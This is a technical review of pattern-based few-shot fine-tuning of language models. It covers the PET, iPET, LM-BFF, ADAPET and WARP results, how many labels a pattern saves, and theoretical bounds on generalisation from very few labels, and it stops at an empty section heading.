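# Pattern-based few-shot fine-tuning of language models: generalisation from very few labels, and the effect of hyperparameters and compute budget

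## How pattern-based fine-tuning works

Pattern-based fine-tuning turns a pretrained language model into a text classifier, usually with few labelled examples. A language model is a neural network that gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of filling a particular place in a text. It learns to do this during pretraining, when an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) over a very large body of text. A classifier assigns labels to texts. For example, it might label a restaurant review "positive" or "negative", or label a pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first. Pattern-based fine-tuning recasts this task as word prediction. The user rewrites each input as a text with a missing word, chooses a word to stand for each label, and trains the model a little further to predict the right word.

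*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) introduced the method as part of a larger procedure, Pattern-Exploiting Training, and motivated it with an example. Suppose a review that praises a pizza has one label, and a review complaining that better sushi costs half as much has another. These two examples don't determine the label for a third review that calls a pizza average and overpriced, because the labels might depend on the food or on whether the review mentions prices. Someone told that the task is about prices would choose the second label, and a pattern is a way to tell the model what the task is.

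### From a pair of sentences to a loss

Textual entailment tasks recur throughout this literature. The classifier must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. For example, the hypothesis "An animal is sleeping" follows from the premise "A dog is asleep on the porch."

A pattern, written P, is a function that turns an input x into a text P(x) with one blank for the model to fill in. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) uses about the plainest pattern possible, "{premise} {hypothesis} ?". For example, P(x) could be "A dog is asleep on the porch. An animal is sleeping. ?", and the model has to supply the next word. This pattern barely describes the task, so experiments are needed to determine how much the wording contributes.

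A verbaliser v maps each label to a word, such as entailment to "Yes" and not-entailment to "No". Each label needs a different word so that the model's answer matches only one label.

Given P(x), the model computes a raw score s(w | P(x)) for every word w in its vocabulary. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) The classifier looks up the scores of the label words and converts them into probabilities:

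$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp s(v(y) \mid P(x))}{\sum_{y'} \exp s(v(y') \mid P(x))}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the possible labels. Suppose "Yes" scores 2.0 and "No" scores 1.0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so entailment gets a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, and not-entailment gets 0.27. The classifier predicts entailment because it has the higher probability.

Training measures how wrong that answer is with the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if "Yes" is correct, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if "No" is correct. A model that gave both words equal probability would have a loss of 0.69 either way.

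### What one weight update changes

The derivative of this loss with respect to each label word's score is that label's probability, minus 1 if the label is correct. In the example, the derivative is −0.27 for "Yes" and +0.27 for "No". Training moves scores against the derivative, so it pushes "Yes" up and "No" down by equal amounts. The derivatives shrink as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.99, they would be −0.01 and +0.01.

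No step edits the scores directly. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule applied backwards through the network's layers, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the optimiser then moves the weights θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The usual optimiser is some version of Adam, which tracks running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on private training, gives the full rule. On the first step, the rule moves every weight up or down by almost exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient. Mosbach and colleagues set η to 0.00001 and went through the training examples 40 times in batches of 32. With 128 examples that comes to 160 updates, so a weight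 that moved in the same direction every time would change by about 0.0016, a small adjustment to a network that already works as a language model.

Because all inputs share the same weights, an update on one example also shifts the model's answers on others. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) builds a framework around measuring how the model's confidence on one example changes after it learns another. Few-shot learning depends on these shifts making the other answers more accurate. An update on the dog example could make "Yes" more likely for pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise, or it could just make "Yes" more likely after any question mark. Examples labelled "No" counteract that general preference for "Yes", which is one reason to draw equal numbers of examples per label, as Mosbach and colleagues did. Even with balanced labels, the model may still learn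 subtler shortcuts.

Implementations differ in which words they include in the denominator. Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training* that if it includes only the label words, as above, the rest of the vocabulary gets no training signal. The score for "oil" could rise above those for both "Yes" and "No" without changing the loss. The alternative is to normalise over the whole vocabulary, as in ordinary next-word training. If "Yes" and "No" together hold a tenth of the total probability, "Yes" gets 0.073, the loss rises from 0.31 to 2.62, and the derivative for "No" drops from 0.27 to 0.03, because most of the downward push now falls on words that are not labels. Much of early training would go into getting the model to answer with one of the two words. Tam and colleagues objected that normalising over the whole vocabulary treats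 a wrong label the same as any other wrong word, and proposed a loss that does so but also penalises the wrong labels separately.

### Masked models and decoder models

The early work used masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa. These models are pretrained to recover hidden words from the context on both sides, so the blank in a pattern can go anywhere. Schick and Schütze give the example "Mia likes pie? ____, Mia hates pie." For sentiment, *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) added "It was ____." after the review and used "great" and "terrible" as the label words. Xie and colleagues still used that template with RoBERTa-large in 2026.

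OPT and Qwen are decoder models, which predict each word only from the words to its left, so the blank has to come last. Otherwise the method is the same, though recent papers often describe it in other terms. For instance, *Financial Text Classification Based On rLoRA Finetuning On Qwen3-8B model* (2025) describes it as instruction fine-tuning. The paper trains the model on an instruction to classify the sentiment of a financial text, with the word for positive, negative or neutral as the target. The instruction serves as the pattern and the mapping from each sentiment to its word as the verbaliser.

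Labels sometimes run to several tokens. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, write the loss for that case as a sum over the label's tokens ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, each conditioned on the ones before it:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(\ell_t \mid P(x), \ell_1, \dots, \ell_{t-1})$$

The loss excludes the prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce the answer rather than reproduce the question. When the label is a single token, the sum has only one term, and the loss is the earlier cross-entropy loss with the full vocabulary in the denominator.

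Few-shot fine-tuning results from OPT may not hold for many current models, because OPT had only learned to continue text when researchers fine-tuned it, while many current models have already been trained on instructions and answers.

### Two other uses for the same labels

Standard fine-tuning replaces the layer that scores words with a new classification layer, which has one row of randomly initialised weights per label. For a two-label task on RoBERTa-large, Gao and colleagues count 2,048 new weights, or 64 per example with 32 training examples. Pattern-based fine-tuning adds none, since it reuses the weights that already score the words "great" and "terrible". The count can be slightly misleading, because both methods usually also update the network's other 350 million or so weights. But the new layer's weights start with no relation to the labels, so training has to establish that relation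 entirely from the few examples.

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, compared the two methods by training RoBERTa-large with a pattern and with a new layer on increasing amounts of data. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, the pattern was worth about 280 extra labelled examples. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the pattern did worse than the new layer. The pattern's advantage also seems limited to small datasets. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on full multiple-choice training sets of about 1,100 to 40,000 examples. A new scoring layer beat training the model to generate the answer's label by 2 to 3 points at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the two methods performed equally well in models above 3 billion. There is therefore little reason to use pattern-based fine-tuning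 by default when labels are plentiful.

In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The user puts labelled examples in the prompt, each formatted with a pattern and a verbaliser, and adds the new input at the end for the model to complete. This requires no training, but the model has to process the examples as well as the new input, and together they must fit within its maximum prompt length. OPT accepts 2,048 tokens, and 32 examples from RTE exceed that limit. Newer models accept far longer prompts.

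LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds two thin trainable matrices, A and B, so that a layer that computed hW from its input h now computes hW + hAB. B starts at zero, so the added matrices do not change the pretrained model's computation at the start of training. For a square W of width 1,024 and a LoRA rank of 8 (the narrow dimension of A and B), A and B together have 16,384 trainable parameters, compared with about a million in W. LoRA can be used with a pattern or with a new classification layer.

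### Counting labels, runs and accuracy

Papers report the number of labelled examples either as a total, N, or as a number per class, K. Gao and colleagues set K to 16, so a two-class task has N = 32 and a five-class task has N = 80. Mosbach and colleagues report N, so their 16 examples on a two-class task are half of Gao's 32. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) still uses K. It trains LoRA on 5, 15 or 25 examples per class, and 25 per class gives 50 examples for classifying reviews as positive or negative and 150 for sorting questions into six types.

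Those totals can leave out the labels used for validation. A hyperparameter is any setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the number of updates. The natural way to choose one is to try several values and compare accuracy on a validation set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training. Gao and colleagues used a validation set as large as the training set, so their K = 16 on a two-label task takes 64 labels altogether. Researchers also use validation sets to choose between checkpoints, the copies of the model saved at different points in a run. In true few-shot learning, all these choices use only the same few labels as training.

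The test set is for measuring the final result and should not influence any choice. Public benchmarks often keep their test labels secret, so researchers use the part labelled "validation" as a test set and report accuracy on that. It takes some reading to find out whether they also used it to pick settings.

A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new layer. A data seed fixes which labelled examples a researcher draws from the full dataset. Two draws of 16 examples can have none in common, so Mosbach and colleagues drew ten training sets for each value of N.

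In-domain accuracy is accuracy on unseen examples from the same dataset as the training examples. Out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on the same task with inputs from a different distribution. A challenge set is a harder out-of-domain test, built so that a common shortcut gives wrong answers. HANS, a challenge set for entailment, targets the shortcut of answering "Yes" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. For example, "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer saw the doctor", though both sentences use the same words.

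These accuracies should be compared with the majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. The baseline is 52.7% on RTE and 50% on HANS. MNLI is a much larger entailment dataset with a third label, "neutral", so its baseline depends on how the researcher reduces the labels to two. It is 51.2% if the neutral examples are dropped and 64.5% if they are merged with the contradictions. An accuracy of 60% would be a modest success in the first version but below the baseline in the second. The baseline for QQP, a dataset of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, is 63.2%, and only 10 of the 70 OPT models that Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on 16 examples beat it.

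An accuracy figure for a few-shot model means little unless we know whether the model beats the majority class and standard fine-tuning on the same N labels. We also need to know whether the result would hold with another draw of examples, another pattern, a different learning rate or a longer run, and whether extra labels were used to choose the settings. A further check is whether the model still gets the answer right when the inputs change and a shortcut stops working. Checking takes a lot of compute because each combination of settings needs its own run. Five learning rates, four training lengths, three patterns and ten data seeds already make 600 runs for one model on one dataset at one value of N.

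## Benchmark results with a few dozen labels

The evidence for pattern-based fine-tuning comes mostly from experiments published between 2020 and 2022. With 10 to 100 labels per task, the systems tested usually scored well above standard fine-tuning, and some scored above GPT-3, which has hundreds of times as many parameters. Most of these systems also used additional data, such as thousands of unlabelled texts or a large validation set, which affects how much of the improvement can be attributed to the pattern.

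### Pattern-Exploiting Training

Someone with ten labelled examples can think of several sensible patterns but has no spare labels for finding out which one works best. Schick and Schütze designed Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET) around this problem. It uses all the patterns, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model with each pattern. Schick and Schütze did this three times per pattern with different seeds, so four patterns gave twelve models. Training on so few examples can damage what the model learned in pretraining, so they mixed in a little ordinary masked-word prediction on unlabelled text.
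2. Use all these models together to label a large set of unlabelled texts, 10,000 for each label in the task. Each text gets a probability for every label, known as a soft label.
3. Train a final model on the soft labels, using a new classification layer and no pattern.

The end product is therefore a standard classifier, and the patterns serve only to make its training data. In step 2, the ensemble's score for a label y is a weighted average over the patterns:

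$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_P w_P \, s_P(y \mid x)}{\sum_P w_P}$$

PET weights each pattern by its accuracy on the labelled examples before any training, though equal weights worked about as well. It then halves the scores before turning them into probabilities, which makes the labels less extreme. For example, scores of 2.0 and 1.0 become 0.62 and 0.38 instead of the 0.73 and 0.27 they would give without halving.

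With this procedure, a bad pattern can put many wrong labels into the final training set. The iterative version, iPET, adds several rounds of training before the last step. In each round, a random quarter of the other models label new examples for each model, favouring texts on which their predictions are confident. Each model then trains again on its enlarged set. The sets grow fivefold each round until they hold at least 1,000 examples, so 10 labels become 50, then 250, then 1,250. iPET can also start with no labels, by having the untrained models label the first ten examples.

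Schick and Schütze tested both versions with RoBERTa-large on four English datasets: Yelp reviews (one to five stars), AG's News (four topics), Yahoo Questions (ten topics) and MNLI with all three labels. The table gives accuracy in percent. At N = 10, the Yahoo training set had one example per topic.

| N | Method | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average pattern, no training | 33.8 | 69.5 | 44.0 | 39.1 |
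| 0 | iPET | 56.7 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| 10 | Standard fine-tuning | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 10 | iPET | 57.6 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 43.2 |
| 50 | Standard fine-tuning | 44.8 | 82.1 | 52.5 | 45.6 |
| 50 | PET | 60.0 | 86.3 | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| 50 | iPET | 60.7 | 88.4 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| 100 | Standard fine-tuning | 53.0 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 100 | PET | 61.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
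| 100 | iPET | 62.9 | 89.6 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| 1,000 | Standard fine-tuning | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

With 10 labels, standard fine-tuning did no better than guessing on any of the four datasets. PET's lead over it on Yelp was 32 points with 10 labels, 9 with 100 and 2 with 1,000. On MNLI, the lead grew from 8 points with 10 labels to 27 with 100, then fell to 12 with 1,000.

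On the two topic datasets, iPET with no labels came within about two points of iPET with 100. The pretrained model could already sort texts by topic once it had a pattern, and repeated self-labelling accounted for most of the remaining improvement, so these results are weak evidence of learning from a few examples. MNLI is a better test, since 100 labels raised iPET's accuracy there by 25 points. Surprisingly, its accuracy on MNLI was 10 points lower with 10 labels than with none.

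How much of PET's advantage came from the unlabelled text? Schick and Schütze gave standard fine-tuning the same text on Yelp, by first continuing RoBERTa's pretraining on it. That helped, but the result was still clearly below PET. They also scored single patterns at N = 10, without the final classifier. The best pattern on Yelp reached 52.4% and the worst 39.6%, against 52.9% for full PET. So a lucky choice of pattern would have done nearly as well as the whole procedure, and PET's main service was to protect against an unlucky one. (These single-pattern models had also seen some unlabelled text, through the masked-word training in step 1.)

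PET also beat two methods designed for learning from unlabelled text, UDA and MixText, which train on paraphrases made by translating texts into another language and back. With 10 labels and the smaller RoBERTa-base, PET scored 84.1% on AG's News, MixText 81.1% and UDA 72.6%. The comparison favoured UDA and MixText, because Schick and Schütze used the test set to choose the training length for those two methods but did not use it to tune PET.

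The standard deviations for PET are usually 0.3 points or less. They come from three repetitions on the same labelled examples, which Schick and Schütze took from the start of each training file, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with other examples.

### The comparison with GPT-3

GPT-3 drew attention in 2020 because it could do many tasks by in-context learning with just 32 examples. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) asked whether PET could match it using ALBERT-xxlarge, a masked model with 223 million parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 785 times as many.

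The test was SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight tasks. Apart from RTE and WiC, they are BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), CB (entailment with three labels), COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect), WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to), MultiRC (judging proposed answers to a question) and ReCoRD (filling in a missing name). Answers in COPA, WSC and ReCoRD can be several tokens long, so Schick and Schütze extended PET to fill several blanks, starting with the one where the model was most confident.

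The table gives scores on the hidden test sets. CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD each have two official scores, and the table gives the mean of the two, as the benchmark average does. The last column shows ADAPET, a later variant of PET.

| Task | GPT-3 | PET | iPET | ADAPET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| CB | 63.8 | 73.7 | 84.4 | 87.2 |
| COPA | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 85.4 |
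| RTE | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| WiC | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 53.5 |
| WSC | 80.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 85.6 |
| MultiRC | 53.0 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| ReCoRD | 90.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Average | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 76.0 |

PET scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-3 on average, but a model trained on the full training sets scored 89.3, far above both. On WiC, neither PET nor GPT-3 did much better than guessing. GPT-3 models closer to ALBERT's size did much worse than PET. On the validation sets, the version with 350 million parameters averaged 56.2, compared with 74.1 for PET.

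Unlabelled text did not improve PET's average score on CB, RTE and MultiRC. When Schick and Schütze skipped the final classifier and used the ensemble directly, which needs no unlabelled text, the average was 68.0, compared with 66.6 for full PET and 43.0 for standard fine-tuning on the same 32 examples. The unlabelled text was useful mainly for compressing the ensemble, which has three models per pattern, into one model.

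iPET did seem to gain from unlabelled text, but nearly all of its lead over PET came from CB. PET's two scores on that task were far apart, with 87.2% accuracy and an F1 of 60.2. This F1 gives each of the three labels equal weight however rare it is, so PET was probably missing one rare label almost entirely. iPET raised the F1 to 79.9. CB and RTE have very small training sets of their own, so Schick and Schütze filled up their unlabelled sets to 20,000 texts with sentence pairs from MNLI. A user with a new task might have no such related dataset to borrow from.

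PET's win over GPT-3 also depended on the choice of model. In another comparison on the same three tasks, again without the final classifier, PET averaged 71.8 with ALBERT, 63.7 with RoBERTa-large and 52.0 with GPT-2 medium. GPT-3 averaged 65.4, so PET beat it only with ALBERT. The labelled examples mattered too. PET ensembles trained on three different draws of 32 examples averaged 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6, and the second of these was below GPT-3's average.

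Schick and Schütze compared the two ways of using labels more directly by running both on the same model, XLNet, which accepts longer inputs than ALBERT. PET reached 88.7% accuracy on CB and 60.4% on RTE, while in-context learning reached 56.3% and 49.5%. For models of that size and period, updating the weights was clearly the better use of 32 labels. This may not hold for current prompted models, which a later section covers.

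### LM-BFF: more tasks and no unlabelled text

Gao and colleagues stopped using unlabelled text and tested the method more widely. Their system, LM-BFF, used RoBERTa-large on 15 English tasks with K = 16. For each task, they drew five training sets, each with a validation set of the same size, and reported the mean result. They used each draw's validation set to choose the learning rate, batch size and checkpoint.

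Gao and colleagues added two techniques to plain pattern-based fine-tuning. The first uses T5, a model pretrained to fill gaps of any length, to generate patterns automatically. For a film review labelled positive, T5 receives the review followed by a gap, the word "great" and another gap. They searched for fillings that were probable across all the training examples taken together, which produced wordings such as "A great one." They then fine-tuned a model with each candidate pattern and kept the one that did best on the validation set. A person still has to supply the label words.

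The second technique is adapted from in-context learning. It adds one solved example per label to each input, in both training and testing. They come from the half of the training set most similar to the input. At test time, the system averages its predictions over 16 sets of examples chosen this way.

The table shows seven of the tasks. Scores are accuracies except on MRPC and CoLA. MRPC is a paraphrase task scored by F1. CoLA is a test of whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and it is scored by a correlation, with guessing at 0. SST-2 contains film reviews, SNLI is an entailment dataset with three labels, and TREC contains questions of six types.

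| Task | Pattern, no training | Standard fine-tuning | Pattern-based fine-tuning | With both additions | Standard, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
| SNLI | 49.5 | 48.4 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 92.6 |
| MNLI | 50.8 | 45.8 | 68.3 | 70.0 | 89.8 |
| RTE | 51.3 | 54.4 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 80.9 |
| TREC | 32.0 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 89.4 | 97.4 |
| MRPC | 61.9 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 78.1 | 91.4 |
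| CoLA | 2.0 | 33.9 | 9.3 | 21.8 | 62.6 |

Over all 15 tasks, counting both of MNLI's test sets, fine-tuning with a hand-written pattern scored 8.6 points higher on average than standard fine-tuning. The two additions together raised the average gain to 11.3 points. The gains were largest on entailment and sentiment. A hand-written pattern did worse than standard fine-tuning on TREC, MRPC and CoLA. Gao and colleagues suggest that the pattern does poorly on CoLA because the dataset's ungrammatical sentences are unlike anything the model learned to predict in pretraining.

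A baseline that always answers "equivalent" gets an F1 of 81.2 on MRPC, higher than any few-shot system in the study.

These results, like PET's, depended on the pretrained model. When Gao and colleagues switched to BERT-large, the pattern's gain on SNLI fell from 29 points to 8, and on MRPC the pattern now scored nearly 8 points lower than standard fine-tuning. A pattern can only draw on what the model has already learned, so a gain measured on one model is weak evidence of a gain on another.

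### ADAPET and WARP

Tam and colleagues also dropped the unlabelled text, and tried to get more training signal out of each labelled example. Their method, ADAPET, changes the loss in two ways. The first change is the one described earlier: it takes probabilities over the whole vocabulary and penalises the wrong labels separately. With q for these probabilities and y* for the correct label, the loss is

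$$L_D = -\log q(y^* \mid x) - \sum_{y \neq y^*} \log\bigl(1 - q(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

In the earlier example, where "Yes" is correct and "No" has a probability of 0.027, the second term adds 0.03 to the loss. If "No" had a probability of 0.9, the term would add 2.30.

The second change, label conditioning, trains the model to predict input words given the label, instead of the label given the input. It writes a label word into the blank and hides some of the input's words for the model to recover. With the correct label "Yes" in place, the model should predict the hidden word "sleeping" in "An animal is sleeping", while with the wrong label "No", training lowers the probability of "sleeping". Each labelled example thus provides many prediction problems, where PET's loss provides one.

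Both changes helped on RTE. With one pattern and 250 training steps, PET's loss gave 57.0%, the new label loss 64.3%, and both changes together 75.1%. On CB, the new label loss alone did not improve accuracy, but label conditioning added 16 points. It isn't clear why label conditioning works so well. Many hidden words, such as "the", are equally likely under either label, so there is little reason to lower their probability. But when Tam and colleagues hid only the more distinctive words, scores fell on all four tasks they tried.

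ADAPET averaged 76.0 on the test sets, 0.6 points above iPET, without using unlabelled text. However, Tam and colleagues used each task's full validation set to choose the checkpoint, the share of words to hide and the best pattern, so the 32 labels were a small fraction of those that shaped ADAPET's result. They argued that PET's settings, which they copied, had presumably come from a full validation set as well. Schick and Schütze say they had no such set and relied on earlier work and practical considerations. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (2022) reports comparisons with checkpoint selection turned off, using the model from the end of 1,000 training steps. A later section covers what happens to such scores without the extra labels.

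Tam and colleagues also tried reintroducing unlabelled text by continuing ALBERT's pretraining on it before fine-tuning. ADAPET's accuracy on RTE fell from 74.7% to 47.7%, and PET's fell by a similar amount. In Schick and Schütze's Yelp experiment, however, the same kind of extra pretraining helped PET. Tam and colleagues guess that accuracy fell because the model never sees the pattern during the extra pretraining, but that was also true in the Yelp experiment. The two experiments differ in model, dataset and amount of text, so the cause remains unclear.

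Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021), in *WARP*, froze all of ALBERT's weights and trained only the vectors that represent the pattern's words and the label words, starting from a hand-written pattern. Each model had 1,024 trainable parameters, and they decided each answer by a vote among 20 models. The method is not strictly pattern-based fine-tuning, but it is closely related and used the same 32 examples for CB and RTE.

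On the test sets, WARP scored 69.1% on RTE, between PET's 67.2% and iPET's 70.8% and about the same as GPT-3's 69.0%. On CB it had a higher F1 than PET (70.2 against 60.2) but lower accuracy (82.4% against 87.2%). Its selection procedure was stricter than ADAPET's. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a learning rate by repeatedly splitting the 32 examples into 16 for training and 16 for validation, and they always kept the last checkpoint. WARP therefore achieved competitive scores on these two tasks without unlabelled text or extra labels.

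### How many labels a pattern saves

An accuracy gain is hard to convert into practical terms, because a user who is unhappy with standard fine-tuning can also label more data. Le Scao and Rush therefore measured how many labelled examples a pattern saves. They trained RoBERTa-large on sets ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset, with four runs of each method at each size.

This gives two curves of accuracy against number of labels. For any accuracy a that both methods reach, let n_S(a) be the number of labels standard fine-tuning needs and n_P(a) the number the pattern needs. The advantage is the average difference over the range of accuracies that both curves cover:

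$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} \int_{a_{\min}}^{a_{\max}} \bigl( n_S(a) - n_P(a) \bigr) \, da$$

If pattern-based fine-tuning reaches 60% with 50 labels and 70% with 200, while standard fine-tuning needs 250 and 600, the pattern saves 200 labels at 60% and 400 at 70%. With straight lines between the points, the average advantage over that range is 300 labels.

Le Scao and Rush's main figures use the best of the four runs at each size. Their appendix uses the mean instead, which completely changes some of the results. The ranges come from recalculating the advantage with one run of each kind left out.

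| Task | Labels saved, best runs | Labels saved, mean of runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 4,526 ± 266 |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 1,139 ± 285 |
| MultiRC | 384 ± 378 | 399 ± 77 |
| COPA | 288 ± 242 | 292 ± 212 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | 72 ± 71 |
| WSC | 281 ± 137 | −490 ± 402 |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 81 ± 2 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | 447 ± 190 |

From the first column to the second, the number of labels the pattern saves on RTE falls from about 280 to about 70, and the sign of the saving changes on WSC and WiC. Some runs failed badly, and taking the best of four hides those failures. The first column is more relevant to someone who can do several runs and has labels to identify the good ones, and the second to someone who will train once and use the result. The pattern shows a clear benefit in both columns only on MNLI, BoolQ and CB.

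These figures don't measure the saving for a user with 32 labels, because they average over the whole range of accuracies, including levels that take hundreds or thousands of labels to reach. Le Scao and Rush also held out 50 to 500 labelled examples per SuperGLUE task for validation, so even their models trained on 10 examples depended on more than 10 labels.

A pattern can still save many labels when it barely improves accuracy. On Le Scao and Rush's large datasets, the saving in labels held up but the gain in accuracy was smaller. A saving of 3,500 labels is large compared with 32, but it is under 1% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, and the accuracy curve is almost flat near that size. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on SNLI, LM-BFF and standard fine-tuning converged at around K = 256, or 768 labels. The gap closed more slowly in Schick and Schütze's experiments on x-stance, a dataset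 of political comments in several languages. In German, PET led by 23 points of F1 with 1,000 labels, by 8.5 with 4,000, and by 1.3 with all 33,850.

### Averages and generalisation

Ranking these methods by their average scores would be a mistake, because they didn't have the same resources.

| Study | Training labels | Validation labels | Unlabelled text | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schick and Schütze, PET on four datasets | 10 to 1,000 in total | None | 10,000 texts per label | Several per task, hand-written |
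| Schick and Schütze, PET on SuperGLUE | 32 | None | 400 to 20,000 texts per task | Usually several per task, hand-written |
| Gao and colleagues, LM-BFF | 16 per class | 16 per class | None | One, hand-written or generated by T5 |
| Tam and colleagues, ADAPET | 32 | Full validation set, 57 to 10,000 | None | Best of the hand-written PET patterns |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, WARP | 32 | None beyond the 32 | None | Hand-written starting point |
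| Le Scao and Rush | 10 to full dataset | 50 to 500 on SuperGLUE | None | Best of the hand-written PET patterns |

The averages do support the claim that the approach works on more than one kind of task. Gao and colleagues did most of their development on just two of their 15 tasks, so gains across most of the other 13 are good evidence that the method carries over to new tasks, at least with RoBERTa-large.

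Small differences between averages mean much less. PET's 2.2-point lead over GPT-3 came entirely from CB and WSC, and the two systems were level on the other six SuperGLUE tasks. The WSC test set has 146 examples, so PET got only about 12 more answers right there.

An average over runs can also hide failures that matter to a user with only one labelled set. In *PERFECT* (2022), PET averaged 88.4% on CR, a set of customer reviews, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, but its worst run scored 68.8%, more than six standard deviations below the average. On TREC, the average was 85.0% and the worst run scored 70.6%.

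Nearly all these scores are in-domain accuracies, which can't reveal that a model relies on a shortcut such as word overlap if the shortcut works equally well on the training and test examples. A few tests did use different kinds of data. One of MNLI's two test sets covers genres absent from the training set, and PET and LM-BFF did about as well on it as on the other. Schick and Schütze also tested German and French x-stance models on Italian comments, where PET still led standard fine-tuning by 24 points with 1,000 labels. But word overlap can still work as a shortcut in a new genre or language, so a model that relied on it could also do well on these tests.

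## Theories of why a few labels can be enough

RoBERTa-large has about 350 million weights, so fine-tuning can usually get it to label 16 training examples correctly. This is very little evidence that it will label new examples correctly, because there are 65,536 ways to assign two labels to 16 texts, and a network of this size can presumably fit most of them, including the wrong ones. If the model does well on unseen text, the reason must be what it learned in pretraining and how the pattern and the training procedure use that knowledge.

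### How little 16 labels can guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows how weak the evidence from 16 labels is. Take a classifier that someone fixed before seeing the labels. Let e be its true error rate and ê its error rate on n independently drawn examples. Then

$$P(e - \hat{e} \geq t) \leq \exp(-2nt^2)$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 20 / (2n)), which is 0.31 for n = 16. If the classifier gets all 16 examples right, we can be 95% confident only that its accuracy is above 69%. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here, and an exact calculation for a perfect score gives 83%. Reducing t to 0.1 takes 150 labels.

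Fine-tuning weakens the guarantee further, because it uses the labels to choose the classifier. Each of M candidate classifiers could score well by luck, and adding up those chances replaces ln 20 with ln(20M). At M = 149, a perfect score on 16 examples guarantees an accuracy of only 50%, which is no better than guessing between two balanced labels. If every setting of 350 million weights counts as a candidate, the formula gives no guarantee.

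These are worst-case bounds, so they don't imply that few-shot learning fails, but they narrow down why it can work. Either the pretrained model is nearly right before training starts, or training favours a small set of classifiers that tend to be right.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how small that set could be. They replaced ordinary fine-tuning with

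$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's score. For RoBERTa-large it was about 207 on MRPC and 774 on QQP, while the smaller BERT-base needed 1,608 and 8,030. When they pretrained a RoBERTa-base from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six classification datasets fell steadily as pretraining went on, although pretraining never used those datasets.

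This is good evidence that pretraining lets a simple adjustment produce a useful classifier, but 207 numbers are still far too many for the formula above to give a useful guarantee from 16 labels. Stored at 16 bits each, they allow 2^3,312 different models, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points would take about 115,000 labels. Aghajanyan and colleagues also measured the dimension with MRPC's full training set of about 3,700 examples, and with a new classification layer instead of a pattern. Their own bound, in which the gap grows like √(d/m) for m examples, applies only to models trained through the projection, and nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a small space.

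### Tasks that pretraining nearly solves

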